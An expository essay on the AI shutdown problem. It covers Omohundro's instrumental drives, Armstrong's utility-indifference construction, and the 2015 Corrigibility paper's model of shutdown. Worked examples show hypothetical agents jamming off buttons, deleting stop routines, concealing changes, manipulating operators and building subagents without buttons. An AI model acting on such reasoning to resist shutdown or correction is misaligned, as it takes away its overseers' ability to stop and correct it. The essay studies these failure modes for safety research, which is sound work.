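# Failed attempts to make explicitly specified utility maximizers accept shutdown

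## Why an agent with a known goal resists being switched off

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing a capable artificial agent that stops when its operators tell it to. Thornley, an Oxford philosopher, defines it by three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, it does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise it pursues its goals competently. The third condition excludes objects that meet the first two only because they do nothing. He credits the problem to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues' *Corrigibility* (2015), a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A "corrigible" agent tolerates or assists correction by its designers, including shutdown and changes to its goal.

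Between 2010 and 2016, a few researchers worked on what looks like the easy version of the shutdown problem, in which the designers write the agent's goal themselves as a formula, so nobody has to guess what it is. Stuart Armstrong began the work in 2010 by proposing a way to make an agent indifferent to whether a given event occurs, and the 2015 paper "Corrigibility" supplied a formal model of shutdown. Every formula they tried for making the agent accept shutdown failed. Even an agent with a harmless goal needs a special formula before people can turn it off, because of how it chooses between actions.

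### What shutdown costs a maximizer

A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For a machine in a paperclip factory, the number might be how many paperclips get made. Since the machine can't be sure what its actions will lead to, it can score each action by its expected utility, which is found by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An action with an even chance of making 100 paperclips or 20 has an expected utility of 60, which is higher than that of an action guaranteed to make 55. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

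The agent's choices depend only on how the utilities of different outcomes compare. If the designers add 500 to the utility of every outcome, or double every utility, the agent makes exactly the same choices. Several of the later constructions depend on this fact.

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave in Memphis in March 2008, has the usual argument for modeling a powerful machine as a utility maximizer. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel only to end up where they started. Other agents can also take money from anyone with preferences like that. A theorem that goes back to John von Neumann in the 1940s connects freedom from this kind of exploitation with behaving as if one maximized expected utility. Omohundro predicted that a machine able to inspect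 and improve itself would remove such weaknesses and so end up close to a maximizer, though the theorem doesn't prove this.

Now give the factory machine an off button. Suppose it expects to produce 1,000 units if it keeps running and none if it stops. It puts the chance that an operator presses the button at 0.3. It could also block the press, by jamming the button or by talking the operator out of it, at a cost of 50 units of lost production. Its two options come out like this:

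- Leave the button alone: 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 0 = 700
- Block the press: 1,000 − 50 = 950

So it blocks the press. More generally, if an agent expects utility *V* from running and *S* from stopping, and the probability of a press is *p*, it will block whenever the utility *c* it gives up by blocking is less than *p* × (*V* − *S*). In the example, the machine would give up anything short of 300 units to keep the button out of use. If the chance of a press fell below 0.05, it would leave the button alone, because blocking would gain it less than the 50 units it gives up. A machine that leaves its off button alone during a test may therefore be doing so only because blocking would use up too much utility, and operators can infer little about what it would do if blocking took less or a press were more likely.

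The calculation includes no term for a wish to live. The machine's incentive to stay on depends on the difference between *V* and *S*, and it would be zero if the goal scored running and stopping equally. *Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, makes the same point about an agent that produces smiles or paperclips. The agent resists shutdown because it expects fewer of them afterward, and it needs no separate goal of survival. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has a well-known example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. In the Scientific American version, the robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

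The agent would resist shutdown even if its designers knew its utility function exactly. They could do the same calculation, get the same 950 against 700, and predict the resistance.

Soares and colleagues claim that the incentive holds for "almost any utility function", because an agent can usually reach higher values of its function by continuing to operate. The exceptions are odd cases, such as a function that gives its top score to being off. They also argue that learning that its programmers meant to give it a different goal would not by default make the agent adopt that goal. The agent rates every plan by the function it has, and a future in which the programmers replace that function scores poorly. The discovery might even give the agent a reason to hide the mismatch from them.

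### The chess robot and its critics

The worry reached print in roughly this form in Omohundro (2008), the paper behind the Memphis lecture. Omohundro began with a chess-playing robot and argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called these tendencies "drives", though he didn't mean built-in urges. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, describes them as instrumental subgoals, tendencies that an agent acts on unless something explicitly contradicts them. In that version, the robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players, so the robot protects itself because it can't win games while it is off.

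In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic, but that some members of his lecture audiences had stood up red in the face to dispute it.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. That is right about ordinary chess programs. Such a program models only the board, so it cannot represent a power cable or act to protect one, and the inequality above does not apply to it. But the argument concerns agents that model more of the world. Arbital specifies that the agent must understand enough of the real world to connect its being switched off with the later shortfall in its goal. Omohundro's lecture likewise limited the claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems. I think the objection is best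 read as showing where the problem begins, since any agent that models its own off switch still has it.

### Why a stop routine in the code is not enough

An obvious way to make an agent stop is to leave its goal alone and write a routine that suspends the machine to disk when someone presses a button, whatever the agent's calculations favour. This works for most machines, and Soares and colleagues agree that simple, less powerful agents are straightforward to program this way. It becomes unreliable when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, physically guarding the button, manipulating the programmers, or building new agents that have no button.

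To an agent that can edit its own code, the stop routine is one more fact about the world that affects production. Suppose that deleting the routine takes the factory machine 5 units of effort. Pressing the button would then do nothing, so deletion yields 995, against 700 for leaving the routine in place. Deletion has the same effect as jamming the button but takes less effort. Arbital adds that the agent might try to conceal the deletion. Operators who noticed it would put the routine back.

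The same article compares three programs, and the comparison explains what goes wrong.

The first program, *P*, is well suited to achieving a goal *U* and explicitly represents *U* as its goal. It has no reason to rewrite itself when given the option. The article's term for this is "reflectively consistent".

The designers then add a stop routine but leave the goal unchanged, which gives a second program, *P′*. This program still searches for ways to produce paperclips, and it correctly predicts how the stop routine will affect future production. Because of the stop routine, the code the machine is running is no longer the best code for achieving *U*. This makes *P′* reflectively inconsistent, and its search for ways to produce paperclips will identify removing the routine as a good move.

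For the third program, *P\**, the designers change the goal as well. They look for a new utility function *U\** such that an agent maximizing it would choose to have code like *P\**, including its shutdown behaviour. If they succeed, the program is consistent again and the agent would keep the suspend routine. If its code had no such routine, the agent would write one.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that an AI able to change its goal would leave it in place, because it would judge any change by the goal it already has. He was answering people who kept telling him that a friendly AI was impossible because a powerful enough system could always rewrite itself to escape any constraint. He replied that they had confused the ability to make a change with a motive to make it. As an example, he said he would not knowingly swallow a pill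 that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

An agent that protects its goal from change would keep a goal that truly favoured stopping on command, which is the hope behind *P\**. It would also keep a mistaken goal, and would have reason to defend it against the designers. Yudkowsky's chapter describes a stage of development in which programmers can still change the code without the AI's consent, and a later stage in which they can't. In the later stage they depend on the goal system they built earlier. If that system works in a way they didn't foresee, the AI may resist correction, and will probably win if it is smarter than they are. At either stage, the agent's goal gives it no reason to protect a stop routine that the goal doesn't support.

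Omohundro listed three exceptions to goal preservation in his lecture. A utility function might refer to its own stored value, so that editing the value is the best way to satisfy it. Storing the function might take up so much memory that the agent does better by deleting unused parts. Or an agent might add a preference for retaliation and reveal it to rivals as a deterrent, a case he credited to Carl Shulman. None of these exceptions gives an agent a reason to keep a stop routine that works against its goal.

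Locking the code away doesn't obviously help either. Omohundro considered putting operating-system barriers around the program and giving the system a revulsion at changing itself. He expected a capable system to look for ways around both. It could build a proxy agent to run the computations it was unable to run itself, or write an interpreted layer on top of the locked code and change that instead. He didn't prove that every lock fails, and a good enough one might hold against a given machine for a long time. But the designers would have to anticipate every route, since the agent needs only one that they missed.

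Soares and colleagues object to restraining the agent at all, including by adding penalties to its utility function for deception or for blocking the button. A penalty for deception covers only what the designers managed to define as deception. An agent that still gains from misleading them has an incentive to search for ways to do so that fall outside the definition, and Soares and colleagues consider any code that runs such a search dangerous, even if the search is likely to fail. They compare such restraints to a poor fix for a toaster that burns bread, which is to install a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil. For much the same reason, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, rejects an added "conscience module" that works against the AI's preferences, which implies that the goal itself has to favour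 shutdown.

### What "explicitly specified" means

An explicitly specified agent is one whose designers have written down its utility function and decision rule, and can read both. This is a stronger condition than behaving *as if* it had a utility function, which is the most that the argument about driving in circles shows. Alignment Forum's *Utility Functions* notes that the idea of a utility function can help in understanding a system that doesn't explicitly store one, but an observer has to infer that system's function from its behaviour.

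An agent's behavior also depends on what its utility function refers to. A chess robot will probably count its wins in an internal register. Omohundro pointed out that if the designers write "make this register as big as possible", the robot can increase the register without ever playing. If they define utility by games actually won, changing the register adds no utility. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* similarly distinguishes reinforcement learning agents, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward and which might hijack its source, from a future design whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs. The shutdown proposals of 2010 to 2015 mostly concern the second kind.

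Soares and colleagues took as given a utility function for the ordinary task, another that rewards shutting down, the rule by which the agent picks its actions, and the agent's probabilities for what it will observe after each action. They admitted that assuming a satisfactory shutdown function was unrealistic. They did not assume that the function for the ordinary task was correct, and called it a "first stab" at the programmers' goals, untrusted because it might be flawed. Designers want a shutdown button because a goal can be readable and still be wrong.

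An essay at Human Progress argues that this worry leans too heavily on an analogy with evolved organisms, and that properly designed AI systems need not develop ambitions for survival because their goals are conditional and externally controlled. The first objection misses the argument above, which depends only on the difference between 1,000 and zero, not on evolution or ambition. The second deserves to be taken seriously, because designers who control the goal could presumably tell the agent to make paperclips unless someone presses the button, and in that case to stop.

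This conditional goal is the natural first candidate for *U\**, and people can check with pencil and paper whether its formula can work. Being able to read and set an agent's goal would make shutdown easy to secure if someone could write the conditional goal so that the agent keeps its shutdown behaviour and gains nothing by influencing the button. Armstrong made the first attempt to write such a goal.

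## Armstrong's proposal of 2010: an agent indifferent to an event

Armstrong's technical report *Utility indifference* (2010) opens with a person whose finger is on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI whose motives are uncertain. The person will set off the explosives at the slightest hint that the AI is turning against people, which Armstrong calls defecting. As with any off switch, the weakness is that an AI that plans to defect will first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which is only a slight extra difficulty for a very intelligent AI.

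Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, without changing the rest of its goal. If the AI then decided to defect, it would probably ignore the detonator, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail, and the person could use the detonator to destroy the AI.

The direct way to make an AI indifferent to its destruction, giving destruction the same utility as successful defection, requires designers to know which outcomes count as defection and what utility the AI assigns them. If they knew that, they could set the utility of defecting to zero or minus infinity and would not need the explosives. Armstrong needed an adjustment that works even when nobody can identify the bad outcomes.

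### The construction

Armstrong put a random event between the button and the explosives. Pressing the button triggers an event *X*, such as a quantum measurement, which comes out as 1 with probability *p* and as 0 otherwise. The explosives go off if *X* is 1, and nothing happens if it is 0. The designers choose a *p* very close to 1, so the device almost always works. They then have to make the AI indifferent only to the outcome of *X*, which is much easier to define than "defection".

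The construction starts with every possible world in which *X* takes place, where a world is a complete history. It groups together worlds whose histories are the same up to *X*. The worlds in a group *E* therefore differ only in how *X* comes out and in what follows. *E*₁ is the part of the group where *X* = 1, and *E*₀ is the part where *X* = 0.

Let *u* be the AI's original utility function. *U*(*E*₁) is the expected utility of *E*₁, meaning what the AI would expect if it were certain of being in one of those worlds, and *U*(*E*₀) is the same for *E*₀. The new utility function *v* is:

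- *v*(*w*) = *u*(*w*) if *X* never takes place in world *w*, or if it comes out as 0
- *v*(*w*) = *u*(*w*) − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀) if *X* comes out as 1

Armstrong's first proof shows that *v* gives both outcomes the same expected utility. Every world in *E*₁ has the constant *U*(*E*₀) − *U*(*E*₁) added to its utility, so the average over *E*₁ changes from *U*(*E*₁) to *U*(*E*₀). The worlds in *E*₀ keep their old utilities, so their average is also *U*(*E*₀). The probability *p* only sets the weight of each average, and because the averages are equal, the overall expected utility is the same for any *p*.

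His second proof deals with what the AI learns before *X*. The worlds in a group share their whole past up to *X*, so any earlier observation either fits all of them or rules out all of them. The two averages therefore stay equal, and the AI makes the same decisions before *X* for every value of *p*.

Sorting worlds by shared history fixes a flaw in Armstrong's first attempt, which he describes in a blog post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. He had taken one average over all the worlds with *X* = 1 and another over all the worlds with *X* = 0. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information could break the balance. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. Two have *X* = 0 and utilities of 2 and 0, and two have *X* = 1 and utilities of 0 and 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the correction adds 1 to each world with *X* = 1. If the AI then learns something that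 rules out the second world of each pair, it is left with a utility of 2 if *X* = 0 and 1 if *X* = 1, so it cares about *X* again. Sorting by history groups the first worlds of each pair together and the second worlds together. The corrections become 2 and 0, which no earlier evidence can upset.

A commenter on the post thought that an indifferent agent could still cheat by buying a lottery ticket and arranging its own death if the ticket lost, so that it survived only in worlds where it had won. If the agent valued dying as much as surviving, this plan would seem to be worth as much as a win. Armstrong replied that the adjustment compares only worlds with the same history up to *X*. By the time the detonator fires, the ticket has lost whichever way *X* comes out, so the agent values its destruction as it would value surviving with a losing ticket. The commenter accepted this.

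### The detonator in numbers

Suppose successful defection is worth 10 to the AI and destruction is worth 0. Then *U*(*E*₁) is 0 and *U*(*E*₀) is 10, so Armstrong's method adds 10 to the utility of every world with an explosion. The AI then values an explosion as much as successful defection, and the chance of an explosion no longer affects its plans.

In the blog post, defection fails for unrelated reasons 1% of the time if the AI leaves the person alone, and 2% of the time if it also has to take control of the person. Let such a failure be worth 0 and let *p* be 0.99:

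| Plan | Expected utility under *u* | Expected utility under *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Defect and leave the person alone | 0.99 × 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.1 | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 |
| Take control of the person and defect | 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 | 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 |

The original AI takes control of the person. The adjusted AI doesn't, and the explosives destroy it about 98 times in 100.

The same adjustment works on the factory machine that expected 1,000 units if it kept running and none if it stopped. If the signal from its off button passes through a random event, the adjustment adds 1,000 to the value of the worlds in which the machine shuts down. Leaving the button alone is then worth 1,000, against 950 for blocking it, so the machine does not block it.

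But the adjustment also removes any deterrent effect the explosives had. If the AI had no way to take control of the person, defecting would be worth about 0.1 under *u*, so an AI that got even 1 from cooperating would cooperate. Under *v*, defecting would be worth 9.9, so the same AI would defect. One commenter calculated that the AI in the post's example would defect unless cooperation was worth more than 0.99 times as much as being in control. The operators would be left with many destroyed AIs and little idea which ones had been friendly.

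### Ignoring the explosion without a false belief

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes that the adjusted AI acts like an unadjusted AI that believes the explosion is impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief" and illustrate it with a coin toss. An agent convinced that the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent without that conviction will do the same if it gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because the bet can't change what it gets in that case.

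Under the blog post, a commenter asked whether designers could get the same behavior by making the AI assign probability zero to every world with *X* = 1 and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. Armstrong agreed that the effect would be the same, but thought it unwise to make a developing superintelligence believe something false. The AI might work out that people had altered its beliefs, and why. It would also still prefer *X* = 0 to *X* = 1, which could lead it to change the belief back.

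Armstrong had a further reason to change the agent's values instead of its beliefs, which came from applying the method to an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. An oracle might word its answers to manipulate the people who read them. Armstrong suggested sending each answer through a process with a tiny chance of erasing it, and making the oracle value the worlds where people read the answer as if it had been erased. The oracle would then gain nothing by manipulating its readers. If the designers changed its beliefs instead, it would find after nearly every answer that something it thought impossible had happened. The direction of the change also matters, because valuing the erased worlds like the read ones would make the oracle act as if people always read its answers. The same reversal in an off switch would make the AI act as if shutdown always worked.

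Like a false belief about the explosives, the adjustment doesn't cover the observer's other ways of stopping the AI. The commenter who proposed changing the beliefs pointed out that an AI that ignored the explosives would still expect the observer to have other options, such as calling the power plant, so it would keep looking cooperative until it was strong enough to survive them all. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might make little difference to the eventual outcome, though he hoped the AI would spend time on the other countermeasures first. He also admitted that explosives weren't an ideal example.

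The proofs also don't show that the AI is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. They show only that it is indifferent to the result of *X* once *X* takes place. Worlds without a press keep their original utility, and the AI compares them with worlds in which someone presses the button and the device fails. If a failed press would lower its utility, the AI still has a reason to prevent the press. Fallenstein later analyzed the incentives this version gives the AI regarding the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) has a related result for a naive version of indifference, in which shutting down gives the system the utility it would expect on reaching the state where the button is. Naive indifference doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to avoid the button or to become an agent without one.

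### Why a quantum event

Armstrong's proofs allow any random event, but his report recommends a quantum measurement for two reasons.

The event's probability, *p*, should stay constant. The probability of an ordinary coin toss partly reflects ignorance, and an AI that learned enough about the throw could predict the result. It should not be able to change the probability of a quantum measurement's outcome in this way. Armstrong and O'Rourke later defined an event as "unriggable" if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

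The other reason is a division by zero. *U*(*E*₀) is the probability-weighted sum of the utilities in *E*₀, divided by the probability of *E*₀. If the AI works out before the event that *X* can't come out as 0, both numbers are zero and the correction is undefined. The program may then produce an error when the designers most need it to work. For the same reason, the explosives can't be certain to go off, because the correction copies the utility of a possible world in which the device fails. Armstrong accepted a coin toss in a chaotic environment as a possible substitute.

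### Access without understanding

The construction requires designers to be able to read and change *u*, but not to understand it. Commenters on the blog post found this hard to accept. One argued that if the designers could inspect the function, they could check directly that it scored the outcomes they wanted above the ones they didn't, and would need no filter. Armstrong replied that knowing what a utility function is and knowing whether people will like the outcomes it leads to are "completely different things". People have little grasp of the range of possible outcomes and can't imagine some of the ones they would hate.

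A program can average the values of *u* over each of two sets of worlds, and add the difference between the averages to one set, without anybody knowing whether the high-scoring worlds are good. Armstrong expected this filter to be far simpler than the utility function it was applied to. A commenter doubted that a capable AI would keep its utility calculation in a separate piece of code. That is a serious objection for most real systems, but an explicitly specified agent has such a piece of code by definition.

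Access to *u* is not enough, because somebody also has to sort the possible worlds into groups. Armstrong conceded that people are unlikely to manage this. The AI would be much better at it, but he thought it potentially dangerous to leave the job to an AI that was also changing itself and its model of the world.

A lemma in the report makes the sorting a little easier by showing that if *X* is independent of everything before it, the two outcomes also balance over any combination of groups. An AI that can't yet tell two groups apart can therefore apply one correction to both, and refine that correction later if it comes to value them differently. The designers can also run a partial test if they have a cruder version of the utility function that they can understand. They can take any set of worlds they can distinguish and check that the two averages match.

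Armstrong was more worried about an AI that rewrites its own utility function. Applying the filter a second time changes nothing, and any function the filter leaves unchanged is indifferent to *X*. He expected an AI with such a function to replace it only with another of the same kind, because indifference would not normally make it worse off by its own standards. He recommended keeping the filter in one central place in the code, where people could verify it.

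He also warned that this expectation could fail. Another agent might threaten to blow up any AI that had the filter, which would give the AI a reason to drop it. The AI might also keep the filter and raise the utility of defecting in worlds where *X* never takes place. The formula doesn't change utilities in those worlds, so *v* would remain indifferent to *X*, as the proofs require. But the AI would have a new reason to keep *X* from happening.

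### The price of a new goal

In a 2014 blog post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong extended the idea from destroying an agent to changing its goal. He considered an AI that learns its values from people over time. The values it already has while learning give it reason to manipulate the people who teach it.

Armstrong begins with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks that a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Someone who wants the £10 to go to Oxfam instead can leave the donor no worse or better off by giving £9 to the malaria charity, because the donor values £10 to Oxfam as much as the missing £1. Armstrong applies the same reasoning to Gandhi. Gandhi should agree to become a mass murderer if the compensation equals the difference, by his present values, between the expected effects of Gandhi as he is and those of Gandhi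 the murderer.

Designers can compensate an artificial agent with utility when its goal changes from *u* to a new goal, *v*. Armstrong's first formula, which closely follows the Gandhi example, took the amount of *u* that the agent expected without the change and subtracted the amount of *u* it expected after the change. He noticed that this fails if *v* is *u* minus 10. The two goals lead to identical behavior, so the compensation is zero, but the agent ends up 10 lower and will resist the change. If *v* is *u* plus 10, the agent would sacrifice up to 10 to bring the change about. The corrected formula subtracts the expected amount of *v* instead, which cancels any such constant.

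Armstrong didn't want the AI to be eager for better values, since nobody could say how it would get them. He preferred to make it indifferent and put any desire for improvement in a separate part that people could adjust.

### The agent in the 2015 paper

The second half of the 2015 paper gives the corrected formula with proofs. Before the change, the agent maximizes

*U* = *u* + *C*

where *C* is a constant left over from earlier changes. When the signal to change arrives, its function becomes

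*U* = *v* − E(*v* | *u*→*v*) + E(*u* | *u*→*u*) + *C*

E(*v* | *u*→*v*) is the amount of *v* the agent expects if the change goes through. E(*u* | *u*→*u*) is the amount of *u* it would expect if the change failed. As in 2010, the signal passes through a random event that almost always transmits it but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently, so that the second expectation is well defined.

Suppose the designers want to switch the factory machine from paperclips to staples. The machine expects to make 1,000 paperclips if the signal fails and 400 staples if the signal gets through. After the switch, its utility is the number of staples minus 400 plus 1,000, so it expects a utility of 1,000 either way. Before the switch, diverting effort that could have made 50 paperclips to blocking the signal would reduce its expected utility to 950. After the switch, the two corrections are constants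 that don't affect its choices, so it makes as many staples as it can.

Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely on *u* before the transition and purely on *v* after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Three lemmas support this. If the agent can choose between two future goals at no cost to *u*, it doesn't care which one it gets, because each goal has its own expected value subtracted. If it can make the future goal easier or harder to satisfy, the subtraction also cancels any gain from doing so.

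The remaining lemma implies that the agent can pass up a gain for a larger one that it will never collect. Suppose that it can gain 5 units of *u* now, or wait and gain 8 later, but its goal will have changed by then. It waits, because it always picks the action with the highest expected *u* on the assumption that the change will fail. When the later opportunity comes, it no longer cares about *u* and doesn't collect the 8.

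A commenter on the 2014 post said that this amounted to telling the AI that each change almost certainly won't happen, so the usual objections to false beliefs applied. Armstrong replied that the agent knows the change is coming but can't gain anything by using that knowledge. This answers the charge of deceiving the AI, but it doesn't make the resulting plans any more sensible, as the lost 8 units show.

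Armstrong noted that the expected utilities have to be bounded, or at least that the agent must be unable to produce unbounded utility. He also noted that the formula doesn't determine when a goal should change, so it doesn't protect against a bad rule for changing it. Commenters worried that the agent would let saboteurs or accidents alter its goal. Armstrong replied that it would resist every change except those the designers had specified, such as a change that followed certain conversations with certain people. When someone objected that those people might be corrupt or make mistakes, another commenter answered that AI design can't always solve human problems.

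The agent will also give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. The factory machine would melt down all its staple wire the day before the switch if that produced one extra paperclip. Its expected number of staples would fall to zero, but the amount subtracted for them would also fall to zero, cancelling the loss. Armstrong called this a feature of the setup, since indifference requires it, but admitted that it might be undesirable.

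The formula applies to shutdown if *v* is a goal that rewards switching off safely, so it is a candidate for the conditional goal that would let an agent keep its own off switch. But Armstrong noted that an indifferent agent has no motive to protect the equipment that delivers the signal. It wouldn't resist the use of the button, but it might dismantle the button if it needed the metal. Armstrong also noted that the agent may build subagents that lack the updating component. He thought a small tweak might fix both problems.

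## The 2015 model of shutdown and the failure of a fixed reward

Armstrong's formula made an agent indifferent to a signal, but he had not listed everything designers should want from a shutdown button. He helped write such a list in "Corrigibility", with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI released the paper in October 2014 with an announcement that presented corrigibility as a new problem area. Soares gave a talk on the paper the following January at a conference in Austin, Texas.

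Soares and colleagues set four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive the programmers. If a safety measure such as the shutdown button breaks, the agent should tend to repair it, or at least tell someone. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it while it changes itself or builds new systems. They consider failure to produce corrigible agents sufficient reason to give up on a project.

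Shutdown is the crudest kind of correction, so the researchers used it as a small test case for other kinds. They did not expect anyone to attach a shutdown button to a real agent.

### Three steps and five requirements

In the 2015 model, the agent first takes an action from a finite set. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation that tells it which they did. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down.

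The agent assigns a probability to each thing it might observe next, given each possible first action. The model represents manipulation as a first action that lowers the probability of a press, such as guarding the button, hiding a fault or arguing against shutdown. A single action can also cover a lot of activity. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which took up the same model in January 2024, notes that one action might include starting child agents.

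The agent chooses by working backwards. For each first action, it predicts what it would do next with and without a press, and calculates the utility in each case. It weights those utilities by their probabilities and picks the first action with the highest total. The function it maximizes, *U*, therefore assigns a number to every combination of first action, observation and second action.

The designers have to build *U* out of two other functions. The normal utility, U_N, covers the agent's ordinary task, and the shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues set five requirements for the result:

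1. *U* must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. *U* must not give it an incentive to prevent the press.
3. *U* must not give it an incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. *U* must give it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. (A subagent is a program or machine that the agent builds to act on its behalf.)
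5. Otherwise, the agent should maximize U_N.

They knew of no function that met all five. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) condensed the list to three conditions, none of which mentions subagents.

None of the five requirements makes the agent repair a broken button, although that is part of the definition of corrigibility. Armstrong had noticed that an indifferent agent might take its button apart for the metal. Such an agent could still meet the second requirement, because it would want only the metal and would gain nothing from preventing a press.

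### What the designers get for free

The model is generous to the designers. It gives them:

- a written U_N, which may contain mistakes
- a written U_S, which they can trust
- an agent that really does maximize whatever *U* they write, by a rule they know
- the agent's probability for every observation after every first action
- a clear line between observations that count as a press and observations that don't
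- in the simplest version, a test that identifies which second actions count as shutting down

No existing AI system has all of this. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the simplification by comparing it to a textbook exercise about a perfect sphere rolling down a frictionless slope. Someone who can't solve the exercise will have even more trouble with a real ball on a real hill. According to the supplement, many people saw the mathematics and wrongly concluded that MIRI expected AI to be simple and mathematical.

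The comparison is fair if the difficulty comes from wanting an agent to be both capable and correctable, but less fair if it comes from expected utility maximization, which the model assumes. Soares and colleagues left this open, writing that further solutions might have to abandon utility maximization entirely, though they didn't know what could replace it.

*Corrigibility* singles out the trustworthy U_S as the unrealistic item on its list. For an agent that runs on one computer and has had little effect on the outside world, shutting down could mean saving its state to disk and cutting the power. But suppose the agent is halfway through constructing a building when someone presses the button. If it lets go of all its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days after the button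 is pressed. Instructing it to dispose of dangerous materials first is also risky, because it may find a way to satisfy the wording that nobody wanted.

The LessWrong reference entry *shutdown problem* describes how an agent with a good U_S should behave. It should suspend itself safely, perhaps after aborting plans in progress. It should not leave a hidden copy of itself in the world to pursue the old goal, or use all the matter in the universe to guarantee that the original stays off. The agent might do the latter because, if U_S rewards it for being off, a 99.9% chance of staying off scores higher than a 99% chance, which gives it a reason to raise that chance before it stops.

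Nine years after the Austin workshop, *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* still admitted that nobody knew how to construct the two functions. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues more optimistically that shutdown is an easier goal to define than the plausible alternatives. "Be off" may well be easier to define than "do what people want", but U_S also has to specify what the agent should do on the way to being off, so the building site would still be a problem.

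None of this affects the results that follow, because they assume the designers have a perfect U_S. The remaining task, which Arbital calls the "switch problem", is to make an agent change from one utility function to the other when someone presses a button.

### Penalties and uncertain goals

Before trying to combine the two functions, Soares and colleagues considered two alternatives. One was to keep U_N and add penalties for actions such as deceiving the programmers, blocking access to the button, and building new agents without buttons. They rejected this because the agent would still have a reason to search for ways around the penalties.

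The factory machine, for example, expects 700 units if it leaves the button alone and 950 if it jams it. A penalty of 400 for jamming lowers the second figure to 550, so the machine no longer jams the button. But it would still gain 300 units if it could avoid the press altogether. Any method that sacrifices fewer than 300 units, and that the designers didn't think to describe, is still better for the machine than leaving the button alone.

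Even simple search programs find methods nobody described. Soares and colleagues mention a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

The argument against penalties is not a proof, since a long enough list of penalties might work on a machine with few options. But it would work because the machine had failed to find a way around the penalties, and the designers would have no good way to know how long that would last.

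The other way to avoid the job was to make the agent uncertain about its own utility function, so that it would treat people's objections as information. In an example that Soares and colleagues admitted was overly simple, programmers tell an agent to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The programmers expect to be safe because, if the agent does something alarming, they can tell it that they are dissatisfied.

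The agent would research, for instance, whether opiates or stimulants give people more internal satisfaction. When the programmers objected to the drugging, it would record their dissatisfaction and weigh it against the satisfaction the drugs gave everyone else. It would then resist shutdown, because shutdown would end the drugging and lower total satisfaction.

The programmers' mistake was in the rule that tells the agent how to learn from people. The agent is uncertain about what satisfies people but certain that satisfaction is what counts, so more evidence can teach it what satisfies them but will never lead it to reconsider the rule. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that in some sense understood that it might be flawed, but they said they were not close to being able to formalize this.

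Other researchers were more hopeful that uncertainty could help. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that a robot which knows its estimate of utility may be wrong has a natural incentive to let a person switch it off. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* replies that the robot can lose this incentive if programmers make mistakes in setting up the reward function, and likens this problem to the 2015 objection.

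### A fixed reward for shutting down

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. The factory machine's designers would naturally try this conditional goal first.

A conditional goal has an advantage over a stop routine that the agent's goal doesn't support. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* points out that an agent with a conditional goal has no incentive to delete the code that switches goals, because its current utility function gives a low score to making paperclips after the button is pressed. For the same reason, the agent would give its successors the conditional goal too, provided that U_S takes account of what those successors do.

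Soares and colleagues tested the idea in the simplest setting they could. The agent observes only whether the shutdown button was pressed. U_S assigns a fixed reward, *c*, if the agent's second action is to shut down, and a smaller amount otherwise. Whatever the two amounts are, an agent that sees a press will shut down to get the larger one, so the requirement to shut down when the button is pressed is easy to meet.

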